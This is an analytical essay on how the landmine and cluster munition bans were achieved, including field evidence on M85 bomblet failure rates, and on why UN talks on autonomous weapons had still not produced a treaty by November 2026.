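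They could refuse because the United States had no veto. The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide when consensus failed, and only governments that had signed the Brussels declaration could vote. Jakob Selebi, the South African ambassador who chaired the talks, pushed them along so firmly that they finished ahead of their three-week schedule. Press attention also made it awkward for governments to back down. Photographs of Diana, Princess of Wales, walking through an Angolan minefield had been on front pages in January, according to The Independent, and she died the day before the conference opened. Williams believes that having NGOs in the room made it harder for governments to weaken the ban through compromise.

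The ICRC study had not really refuted the argument for a Korean exception. It lists the conditions under which armies had used mines responsibly, including disciplined forces, a fairly static front and enough resources to mark and maintain the minefields. The Korean border arguably met all three. The case against an exception therefore rested more on how other governments would use the precedent than on the effects of mines in Korea.

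Defenders of the weapon also argued for "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time and so might have spared civilians from mines left over from old wars. According to the ICRC study, these mines are still dangerous while active, the mechanism can fail, and a farmer cannot tell a dead mine from a live one. Armies can also scatter them from aircraft or artillery in huge numbers, which makes marking them almost impossible, and lay them repeatedly in a long war. These objections were mostly forecasts, because the study had little evidence from large-scale use. But they identified a real weakness in the proposal, which depended on every army buying the more expensive mines and on the mines working as advertised.

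The final text was not perfectly consistent. It exempts anti-vehicle mines with devices that detonate them if someone tampers with them, a protection that Germany and more than 20 other delegations had supported during the CCW talks. The United States could reasonably ask why those were acceptable when its mixed systems were not. One answer is that the exempted devices are supposed to react only to deliberate tampering, while the mines in a mixed system would explode when anyone walked past. But some anti-handling devices can be set off by an unintentional touch, and several governments insisted that mines with such devices should count as anti-personnel mines.

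### Signing without the largest producers

China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out of the treaty. Critics asked what a ban could achieve without them. Australia, which wanted a treaty that every country would join, warned at the Brussels conference of a "permanent partial solution".

At the Vienna meeting, the ICRC had prepared the reply that no major treaty on the conduct of war had begun with universal support. Two of the great powers voted against the ban on expanding bullets in 1899, and many states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, yet the vast majority of countries observed both rules. These examples favoured the ICRC's case, but Iraq had joined the gas protocol and still used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. A stronger, practical argument was that most countries with serious mine problems were willing to sign, and they would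 benefit from clearance and aid whether or not the major powers took part.

Delegates adopted the treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997. They returned to Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, within Axworthy's deadline, where 122 governments signed it and Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also handed in their ratifications.

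## What did the cluster munition campaign copy, and what did it do differently?

In May 2008, 107 states meeting in Dublin adopted a treaty banning cluster munitions. They had negotiated it outside the CCW in fifteen months, at one government's invitation, much as Canada and its partners had produced the landmine treaty a decade earlier. The campaigners also reused the argument that the weapon kept killing civilians after the fighting stopped, but this time they had better evidence. They had answered claims about self-destructing "smart" landmines mostly with forecasts. When defenders of cluster munitions also promised self-destructing models, researchers counted the duds on a recent battlefield.

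### Two kinds of harm

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters explosive submunitions, or bomblets. Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, the main history of the ban, distinguishes harm during an attack from harm afterwards. Borrie followed the talks as a researcher at a UN institute and interviewed about 90 people, with funding from Norway, which started the process.

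During an attack, the bomblets spread over a wide area, and nobody can aim them individually. One type of American bomb from the Vietnam War released up to 670 bomblets, each with 300 steel balls in its casing, so a single bomb could throw about 200,000 balls across its target. According to Human Rights Watch, a typical volley of six M26 rockets releases 3,864 bomblets over an area with a radius of one kilometre.

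Cluster bomblets that fail to explode remain in fields, gardens and trees. In June 1943 German aircraft dropped about 1,000 bomblets on the English port of Grimsby, and only about a quarter went off within half an hour. By an ICRC count that Borrie quotes, 47 of the 61 deaths came after the raid. Clearing the port took more than 18 days, which the British tried hard to hide from the Germans. The problem was far larger in Laos, which the United States began bombing in 1964. The ICRC (2008) gives an estimate of 9 million to 27 million unexploded bomblets there, assuming that 10% to 30% failed to explode.

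### Why Laos did not lead to a ban

In 1974, before the war ended, Sweden and six other states proposed banning cluster warheads that eject large numbers of small fragments. They were mainly concerned about the wounds and the wide area of effect, and diplomats said little about unexploded bomblets. Earl Martin, an American who had worked with refugees in Indochina, had warned in the *Washington Post* in 1973 that Vietnamese farmers would be finding bomblets for generations. The proposal failed, and the CCW of 1980 restricted napalm and other incendiary weapons but left out cluster munitions.

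Elvira Rosert, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, attributes the difference largely to attention. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) analysed coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from 1945 to 1980. Napalm received about seven times as much attention as cluster munitions, and the newspapers mentioned 14 times as many protests and other mobilising events against it. Readers had first learned about napalm during the Korean War, so the movement against the Vietnam War had a familiar target. Readers could also easily imagine burning to death, whereas press reports rarely explained what a cluster bomb did to the body.

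Carpenter's gatekeeper theory does not easily explain why napalm and cluster munitions fared differently. The ICRC put both weapons on the agenda of its expert conferences in the 1970s, yet only napalm ended up in a protocol. Successive UN Secretaries-General wrote reports about napalm and largely ignored cluster munitions. By 1976 most sponsors of a cluster munition ban had turned to proposals with a better chance of adoption, and only Mexico submitted a draft ban at the final negotiations.

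Comparing two weapons that went through the same negotiations is sensible, but it can't fully separate the effect of attention from that of military value. Rosert points out that American forces used both napalm and cluster munitions heavily in Vietnam, and that opponents of a ban defended napalm as effective. This shows that armies valued both weapons, but not that they valued them equally. The comparison also stops in 1980. To explain the later delay, Rosert's doctoral research tested whether the existing rules on incendiary weapons and landmines had held back a rule on cluster munitions, according to HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*. The landmine campaign certainly kept many of the likely campaigners busy until the late 1990s.

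### From Kosovo to Lebanon

NATO's use of cluster bombs in Kosovo and Serbia in 1999 renewed attention to cluster munitions. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch documented the harm done by bomblets that had failed to explode, and in 2001 the CCW's members agreed to work on explosive remnants of war. The protocol they adopted in 2003 dealt with clearing up after a conflict and did not ban any cluster munition. The Cluster Munition Coalition launched that November, with a steering group drawn mostly from the landmine campaign, and grew to about 300 organisations. Campaigners used the stigma already attached to landmines by calling cluster munitions "de facto landmines", as Rosert and Sauer note.

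Progress was slow at first. In 2006, Belgium became the first country to ban cluster munitions. Handicap International led the lobbying there against strong resistance from arms manufacturers, according to Garcia's *Banning Evil* (2012), but the Belgian government did not then lead an international effort.

In the summer of 2006, Israel and Hizbullah fought a 34-day war in which both used cluster munitions. Israel fired most of its cluster munitions in the last few days. The UN's mine action centre in southern Lebanon, relying on Israeli media reports, put the number of bomblets at around four million. It thought a quarter had failed to explode, which would have left about a million on the ground. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* also gives clearance experts' estimates of failure rates around 25% for many of the types used, and says people couldn't live safely until teams had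 cleared their homes and fields.

The CCW held a review conference that November. Governments that wanted a treaty on cluster munitions sought a mandate to negotiate, but Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and other owners of the weapon opposed a strong protocol. Under the consensus rule, the conference could agree only to discuss the subject further. The same month, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his government would host its own conference in Oslo.

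Norway was an unlikely critic of cluster munitions because its army owned modern ones. Manufacturers had shown it test results with failure rates as low as 1%, and Norwegian People's Aid says these results convinced Norway and many other countries to buy the weapons. In 2004, Norwegian officials told the CCW's members that they would not accept a failure rate above 1% in any weather or terrain. By the time of the Oslo conference, Norway had suspended the use of its own stock.

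### Ottawa's method, with vaguer wording

At the conference in February 2007, 46 states promised to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Borrie calls the declaration "masterfully ambiguous" because a government could sign it and still believe that its own weapons were acceptable. *Cluster Munitions*, an online course on arms control, adds that the phrase drew on the legal idea of disproportionate harm, even though an army could arguably use the weapon lawfully in some circumstances. Campaigners therefore did not have to prove that every use was already illegal. This approach differed from that of the landmine campaign, which had asked governments to accept a total ban from the start.

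Much of the rest followed the Ottawa process. Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See formed the core group. Conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington prepared for the final negotiations in Dublin, where states could again decide by a two-thirds majority.

Survivors of cluster munitions worked as lobbyists throughout. One of them, Slađan Vučković, had been an army deminer in Serbia and lost both arms in April 1999, when the 107th bomblet he was clearing that day exploded. Branislav Kapetanović, another Serbian survivor, thought that just seeing people with such injuries had affected the delegates. Borrie agrees, though many delegates still wanted to keep particular weapons.

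The governments soon divided. A group that called itself the "Like-minded" wanted exceptions for some models, transition periods or protection for joint operations with allies. Others, nicknamed the "Tee-total" states, wanted to ban all cluster munitions. Their main dispute was over bomblets that were supposed to destroy themselves.

### Counting the M85s

Several governments argued that the treaty should ban only bomblets without a self-destruct device, or only those that failed more than 1% of the time. Their best example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet packed 49 to an artillery shell. As it falls, the M85 arms itself and lights a 15-second delay fuse, which should set off the explosive if the impact does not. Manufacturers and owners claimed a failure rate below 1%, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%.

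In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked the claim in southern Lebanon. Colin King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum a scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern a policy adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons. Israel had not said how many shells it fired or where, so the researchers worked this out from the debris. They counted the empty casings and separate base sections that the shells left behind to estimate the number of shells, then multiplied by 49. Clearance teams searched for duds on and below the ground. The researchers also included duds that Lebanese soldiers had already removed, if they could establish exactly where each had been.

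They confirmed 19 places where M85s had fallen and examined six in detail. Three gave firm figures:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

That makes 42 duds among 392 bomblets, or about 11%. The count left out shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened. At the third site, three such shells produced another 43 duds, and including them would have raised the failure rate there to 25%.

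King and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. Clearance teams record a site because somebody has found duds there, so a strike in which every bomblet exploded would never enter the records. They do not claim to have measured an average for all of Lebanon, and other estimates were lower. Chris Clark, who managed the UN clearance programme, gave an average of "at least 6 percent" in the news report *Lebanon*. Another clearance group estimated 1.5% to 3% at one site, although it had not fully searched the area.

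Even if the selection was biased, the manufacturers' figure is hard to defend. If each M85 had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of finding six or more duds from a single shell would be about one in 100,000.

The researchers also photographed the bomblets to prove they had found the right weapon, because Israel had fired an almost identical one without the self-destruct device. The two have visibly different fuzes. Critics could question the researchers' independence, since Norway's foreign ministry paid for the work and Østern co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition's steering committee. But the researchers published their counts site by site, and the defence establishment of a country that owned the weapon took part.

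They had less success explaining why tests and combat gave such different results. In 2006 the Norwegian army had fired 9,408 M85s onto hard gravel and found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%. The ordinary impact fuze works well on hard ground, so the self-destruct device was needed only 35 times and failed nine times. Without it, the rate would have been 1.38%. The trial was therefore a poor test of how the device would perform in mud or thick vegetation. But the ground at the Lebanese sites was mostly hard too. Other possible causes include damage as the bomblets leave the shell, too much spin and faulty detonators. About half the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, which means both fuzes had failed.

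The British Army fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, and the table shows how many duds these would have left at each rate. The last column applies the same rates to all the bomblets in Lebanon, most of which were older American models.

| Failure rate | British M85s in Iraq | All bomblets in Lebanon (about 4 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74%, the British assumption | 760 | 30,000 |
| 1%, the proposed legal limit | 1,030 | 40,000 |
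| 10%, roughly the M85 rate at the Lebanese sites | 10,300 | 400,000 |
| 25%, the UN estimate for Lebanon | 25,700 | 1,000,000 |

A Norwegian ordnance specialist who had served near Basra remembered finding two to four duds per shell, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in all. That is only one person's recollection, but it fits the Lebanese results better than the British assumption.

The table also shows why a 1% limit would not have solved the problem even if manufacturers could have met it. A single American cluster bomb holds 202 bomblets, so at any given failure rate it leaves as many duds as 202 ordinary bombs. Østern's *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities* made this point in response to defenders of cluster munitions, who had argued that every kind of ammunition sometimes fails.

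Some manufacturers and governments preferred to count only "hazardous" duds, meaning armed ones. By that measure, the M85's dud rate was 0.06%. Norwegian testers put unarmed duds in concrete mixers to imitate rough handling. According to Norwegian People's Aid, 19.4% of the M85s tested this way exploded.

The study came out in December 2007, the month of the Vienna conference. Borrie says it weakened the case for newer models and persuaded many governments, especially in the developing world, to support a broad ban. But the Like-minded still pressed hard for their exceptions at Wellington two months later, and relations with the core group became so bad that the process nearly broke down.

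### What counts as a cluster munition

In the CCW, critics of a weapon had to prove that it did unacceptable harm. The Oslo process reversed this by starting with a broad definition of cluster munitions and requiring any government that wanted an exception to argue for it. Borrie describes this as moving the burden of proof onto those who wanted to keep the weapon.

Article 2 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions covers any conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts munitions that release only such things as smoke or flares. It also exempts munitions with explosive submunitions if they meet all five conditions it sets, but the M85 meets none of them.

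| Condition for exemption | M85 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 49 in a standard shell |
| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | 0.292 kilograms |
| Each can detect and engage a single target | Falls without seeking a target |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Burning delay, with no electronics |
| Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it | None |

The ban's definition of a cluster munition contains no failure rate, so nobody has to decide whose tests to believe. A manufacturer also can't avoid the ban by fitting a better fuze to a shell that still holds dozens of bomblets.

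The exemption covers a few expensive artillery shells that release two submunitions with sensors for finding armoured vehicles. These have not had to meet the standard of evidence that the M85 failed to meet, and King and colleagues thought that firing enough of them for a meaningful test would cost too much. Having only two submunitions per shell limits the danger. If a tenth failed, 100 of these shells would leave 20 duds, compared with 490 from 100 shells of M85s. Vučković had wanted a ban on all types but told Borrie that the definition was "maybe the best that we could get".

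Britain had been one of the strongest defenders of the M85. On 28 May, two days before the treaty's formal adoption, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would withdraw all its cluster munitions. France gave up a bomblet with a self-destruct device. Giving up these modern weapons was more impressive than giving up old stock, but their military value may have been falling. Norway's defence research establishment, FFI (2007), concluded that armoured forces had learned to limit the damage from cluster munitions and that a mix of ordinary shells and sensor-guided warheads would clearly be better.

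### Fighting alongside the United States

The United States stayed away from the Dublin conference, but it had told its allies that a ban would damage joint operations. The draft treaty prohibited members from helping anyone else use cluster munitions. Governments worried that a Canadian officer, for example, might commit a crime by calling for air support if an American aircraft responded with a cluster bomb.

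Article 21, the compromise, lets members "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might use cluster munitions. A member still may not use the weapons itself, or expressly request their use where the choice of munitions is within its "exclusive control". It must also urge non-members to join the treaty and discourage them from using the weapons.

Campaigners objected that this permission could excuse what the rest of the treaty forbids. In a coalition, one government rarely has exclusive control over which munitions an ally's aircraft will drop. The article also does not say whether a member may let an ally keep cluster munitions at a base on its territory. On a narrow reading, the article protects soldiers who merely take part in a joint operation, and the ban on deliberate assistance still applies. But the permission begins with the words "Notwithstanding the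 provisions of Article 1", which is where that ban appears, so a government can plausibly claim that the permission covers deliberate assistance too.

In 1997 the governments negotiating the landmine treaty refused American requests for exceptions. In 2008 several of the states that the core group most wanted to include, among them Britain, Canada and Germany, needed the treaty to address joint operations. They probably would not have joined without the clause. The cluster munition treaty opened for signature that December, when 94 states signed, and came into force on 1 August 2010. When Lithuania left it in 2025, Norwegian People's Aid re-released the M85 study. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) maintains that no newer model changes the study's conclusions.

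### The weaker protocol of 2011

The CCW's members had continued their own talks, and in November 2011 they met in Geneva to decide on a protocol. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. It would have permitted newer ones with a single safeguard, such as a self-destruct device, and let states delay some of the restrictions for up to 12 years. The United States championed it, arguing that it would bind countries with very large stockpiles that were not going to join the Oslo treaty, including China, India and Russia.

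This argument was serious because the protocol would have removed many old weapons that the convention could not. The Cluster Munition Coalition replied that governments would be legally approving the kind of bomblet that had failed in Lebanon, three years after they had banned it. Its members lobbied delegations throughout the conference, and the ICRC also criticised the text. Norway, Austria and Mexico led the opposition among governments. On the last day Costa Rica read out a statement from 50 states rejecting the draft, and the conference ended without a protocol.

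The consensus rule that had blocked the campaign in 2006 now protected its treaty. Many of the 50 governments had their own reason to object to the weaker protocol, since they had already accepted stricter rules. But some European members of the treaty had been willing to keep negotiating on the protocol, so membership alone did not make a government oppose it. The lobbying probably mattered most with undecided governments.

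## How did autonomous weapons get onto the agenda, and why is there still no treaty?

When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013, no UN body had a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons. By November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had agreed to hold talks. Those talks were still going on in November 2026, when members met for a review conference and failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

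### Seven months to a mandate

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN Human Rights Council's special rapporteur, or independent expert, on extrajudicial executions, helped the campaign at the start. In a report he presented in Geneva in May 2013, he asked every government to stop testing, making and using "lethal autonomous robotics" until states had agreed on rules. Heyns accepted that such machines might sometimes behave better than soldiers, since they feel no panic or desire for revenge, but he doubted that a machine should ever have the power to decide to kill a person.

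France then took the subject to the CCW. Its disarmament ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was chairing the CCW's annual meeting in November 2013 and proposed a few days of informal expert talks. A chair cannot impose an agenda item on members, but can draft one they have little reason to refuse. The members agreed on 15 November and met for four days the following May.

Governments probably agreed so quickly because the decision committed nobody to any result. Those that were developing autonomous weapons also had reason to prefer the CCW to the Human Rights Council, because any one of them could block a decision in the CCW. And the CCW had had little to negotiate since its talks on cluster munitions collapsed in 2011.

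### From expert meetings to the General Assembly

The members held two more informal meetings, in 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Watch, they then set up the standing expert group. The group had to cancel its first session because of unpaid contributions, and it did not meet until November 2017.

In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed. The principles affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should check whether new weapons are lawful. They do not specify how much control a person must have over an attack. All the governments could accept them because they mostly restate existing obligations.

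At the December 2021 review conference, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the conference instead told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). The group's May 2023 report was again cautious. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, it concluded that states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons, which no government had disputed.

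Austria and other supporters of a treaty then went to the General Assembly, where no single state could stop them. In November 2023 the First Committee adopted the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against it. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in 2024, set up two days of informal consultations in New York and passed by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The third, in 2025, urged the CCW to finish its work with a view to negotiations and passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for the first two resolutions but against the third.

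These majorities were large partly because a government could vote for a report and some consultations without wanting a treaty, as the United States did in 2023 and 2024. But the resolutions put most of the world's governments on record as wanting the matter dealt with.

### Thirty days on one draft

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group worked on a single document, the "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The text grouped governments' proposals under five headings, or "boxes". The chair told diplomats in September 2026 that the group had spent 30 days on it in formal meetings, ten each year, according to a transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

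Working from one text made it possible to ask governments simply whether they would negotiate on that basis. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they would, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The CCW's annual meeting two months later did little to build on this. It lasted 31 minutes and set the dates for the next year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. During the March 2026 session, a group of African states and others joined the declaration, bringing the total to more than 70 states (Varella, 2026, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

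The group adopted its final report by consensus that September. By the chair's account, the agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the laws of war apply, require human judgement and control, and list ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Both descriptions may be fair. The group had never before agreed on so much text, and it reached agreement partly by removing what the most reluctant members disliked.

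### Defining a function

Most proposals for a treaty have two tiers. The first would prohibit some autonomous weapons, and the second would allow the rest under conditions such as limits on the types of target, the area of operation and the operating time.

Governments disagree mainly about what belongs in the first tier. Weapons whose effects nobody can predict or control are the easier case, because a commander could hardly use them lawfully anyway. Since 2021, the ICRC has also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants both prohibitions, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The second would be a real change in the law, since soldiers are normally lawful targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) praises the text that states have been discussing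 as a starting point but criticizes it for leaving out this second prohibition.

Earlier weapons treaties dealt with objects, which are simple to inspect. An inspector can count the bomblets in a shell and weigh one of them. Autonomy is harder to inspect because it is something a weapon does at a particular moment. The same drone might need a pilot in the morning and, after a software update, choose its own targets that afternoon without looking any different.

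A definition also has to deal with weapons that militaries already own. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, without any further human decision. For decades, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and few governments want to give them up. The treaty on cluster munitions treats some autonomy as a safeguard, because it exempts certain shells only if each submunition can find and attack a single target by itself.

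Unsurprisingly, the expert group found the definition difficult. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists three papers on the subject from successive days in September 2025: a revised first box, additional suggestions for it, and further thoughts from the chair on the weapons' "critical functions".

### How much human control?

The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It means that a person should understand what a weapon will do, have time to think, and be able to stop it. The phrase is attractive because almost nobody will argue against such control, but it is hard to turn into a rule.

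An officer might approve a hundred targets suggested by a computer, spending a few seconds on each. A person is in charge of every strike but has little control. A ship's crew might instead fire a missile that homes in on any radar within an empty stretch of sea. Nobody controls the missile after launch, yet the crew may know very well what it will hit. A rule that only required a person to approve each target would allow the first attack and forbid the second. The chair's drafts instead used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows for such differences but leaves much open to dispute.

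The United States objected to the word "control". In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care", Varella reports, and many delegations called this inadequate. Good faith depends on what a person honestly believed, not on whether they could actually control the weapon, so on the face of it a commander who sincerely trusted a defective system could meet the American standard.

Some delegations argued that "human control" does not appear in the existing laws of war. Pakistan replied that safeguards should be judged by whether they can meet present-day challenges, whatever words older treaties used. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes, according to the UN transcript. A rule on those terms would not commit states to any specific form of control.

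### Is existing law enough?

The American case against a treaty, set out in a working paper of 4 November 2026, is more substantial than campaigners sometimes allow. According to Edwards, the United States argued that the laws of war already apply and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. It also argued that governments could adopt and update voluntary rules more quickly, without creating different laws for states that join a treaty and states that don't. It claimed that autonomous functions, if used appropriately, can reduce the danger to civilians. Russia made a similar argument in September and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

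The claim about precision is a serious one, because a weapon that recognises a tank may do less damage than a shell fired at the field where somebody thinks the tank is. Soldiers also kill civilians out of exhaustion, fear and anger. If autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes, a complete ban could lead to more deaths.

But the American paper refers to "appropriate use", and a treaty would be one way to define that. The argument counts much more against a blanket ban than against the two-tier proposals, which would leave many autonomous weapons legal. There is also little public evidence about how often these weapons hit the wrong target in combat, and the M85 bomblet's record in Lebanon is a reason for caution about any manufacturer's figures. Varella reports that in early 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said frontier AI was not reliable enough to power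 fully autonomous weapons. Amodei was talking about the most capable general-purpose models, so his remark doesn't settle whether simpler target-recognition software is reliable enough.

Existing law applies, and a commander who launches an unlawful attack is responsible for it. Supporters of a treaty reply that the people who wrote those rules assumed a human being would judge each attack. In March, the ICRC said that a new text should clarify how the rules apply and add specific measures, which would be more useful than repeating them. Human Rights Watch fears gaps in accountability. If a commander could not have foreseen what the software would do, a court may find it hard to convict anyone.

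The worry about two sets of laws is weaker, because every weapons treaty has that effect, including the CCW's own protocols. Voluntary rules would avoid the problem only because they bind no one. Speed is a better argument for voluntary rules, though the CCW's record suggests that its members can also be slow to agree on non-binding texts.

Leaving the law unchanged also carries a risk, because a government could cite the failed talks as evidence that autonomous weapons are legal. US Army lawyers once made the same argument about blinding lasers, citing Sweden's failed proposals.

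None of this addresses the moral objection to letting an algorithm decide who dies. "That's not something that you can fix with better technology," the ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Better test results could weaken the practical arguments for a treaty, but not the moral one. The moral argument is also the least likely to persuade a defence ministry, which may see little moral difference between being killed by a guided missile and by an autonomous one.

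### Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza

In 2013 the campaign called for a preventive ban. Since then armies have moved much closer to using the weapons routinely. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a data connection were present in the fighting in Libya, although it did not establish that they had killed anyone while operating that way. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, which gives both sides a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone.

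Activists say that armies have used drones that choose and strike targets independently in a few places but have not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them remotely. By the UN's count, drones of all kinds caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. Much of the military AI in the news helps people find targets and would fall outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon.

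The fighting has made the subject more urgent, and diplomats no longer dismiss it as science fiction. It has also made an agreement harder to reach, because commanders have now seen in war how useful drones with some autonomy can be. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

### The review conference of November 2026

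UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called in 2023 for new rules by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Pope Leo XIV supported them.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the CCW's review conference open negotiations on a binding protocol. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, told delegates in September that the committee contributed to the "clarification and progressive development" of the law. Clarification would mean spelling out existing rules, and progressive development would mean adding new ones. Delegations spent part of the November conference arguing over how much of each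 they would accept.

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday, 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda and kept observers out, so delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of work on non-binding guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the seven states' proposal shrank during the week:

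| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
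| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Much of this happened behind closed doors, and Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. But ABC News, NPR and the ICRC all confirm the result, which negotiators announced at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then, according to JURIST, recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

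Some close allies of the United States also opposed treaty negotiations. Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, Stanciuc reports. Britain had been careful in public, praising the expert group's report in September and asking for a mandate that could "command broad support", without mentioning a treaty. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. The French position is close to one of the drafts from Friday night, so the text had gone through a European compromise before it was weakened.

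Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The wording of the mandate advanced a little. States asked for "possible measures" in 2021, for "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now for the instrument itself. They have never agreed to the word "negotiate", and the group still works by consensus, so any member can stop it again in 2028.

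### How many states want a treaty?

The campaign's figures appear throughout the coverage of these talks, but they measure different things.

| Count | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 130 countries | By August 2026 | Every country that has expressed support for a binding instrument |
| More than 70 states | By August 2026 | States ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text; 66 of them belonged to the CCW |
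| 98 states | November 2026 | States that supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, at the review conference |
| About a dozen states | November 2026 | States that the campaign says oppose a binding instrument |

The first figure is larger than the CCW's membership of 128, so it must include some countries that aren't members. It also doesn't show which weapons a country wants to restrict or how soon. The second has the strictest criterion, because a government had to accept a particular text as the starting point to be counted.

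The third comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to the headline, all 98 support an instrument, but JURIST describes the same count as including states that were merely open to negotiating one. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news report that nearly 100 countries favour talks on a "legally binding ban", though some of them may want only regulation. Even on a cautious reading, most of the CCW's members were willing to negotiate, and a small minority prevented negotiations.

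### Why there is still no treaty

Military value explains much of the opposition. The United States, Russia and Israel all develop these weapons and don't want to fall behind one another. Armies probably had less to lose from the bans on blinding lasers and cluster munitions than from a ban on autonomous weapons, in which their interest is growing. But opposition from powerful armies didn't prevent the landmine treaty, which China, Russia and the United States never joined. Military value therefore doesn't explain why the other governments didn't go ahead without those that opposed a treaty in Geneva.

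The same is true of the consensus rule. It let Russia remove the word "negotiate" from a decision of 128 states only because the other governments kept bringing the subject to a body that requires consensus. Countries that wanted a treaty had no alternative ready, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

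The shortage of identifiable victims has probably hurt the campaign too. Landmine and cluster munition survivors lobbied diplomats in person. Nobody can yet do the same for autonomous weapons, and victims may be hard to identify even if such attacks become common, since a drone's wreckage doesn't necessarily show whether a person or a program chose the target. States did ban blinding lasers, which also had few known victims, but blindness is easy to imagine. The distinctive harm of autonomous weapons is much more abstract because it lies in how someone came to be killed.

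The lack of a committed sponsor probably delayed a treaty further, because Canada and Norway had rescued the earlier campaigns by offering to host talks outside the CCW.

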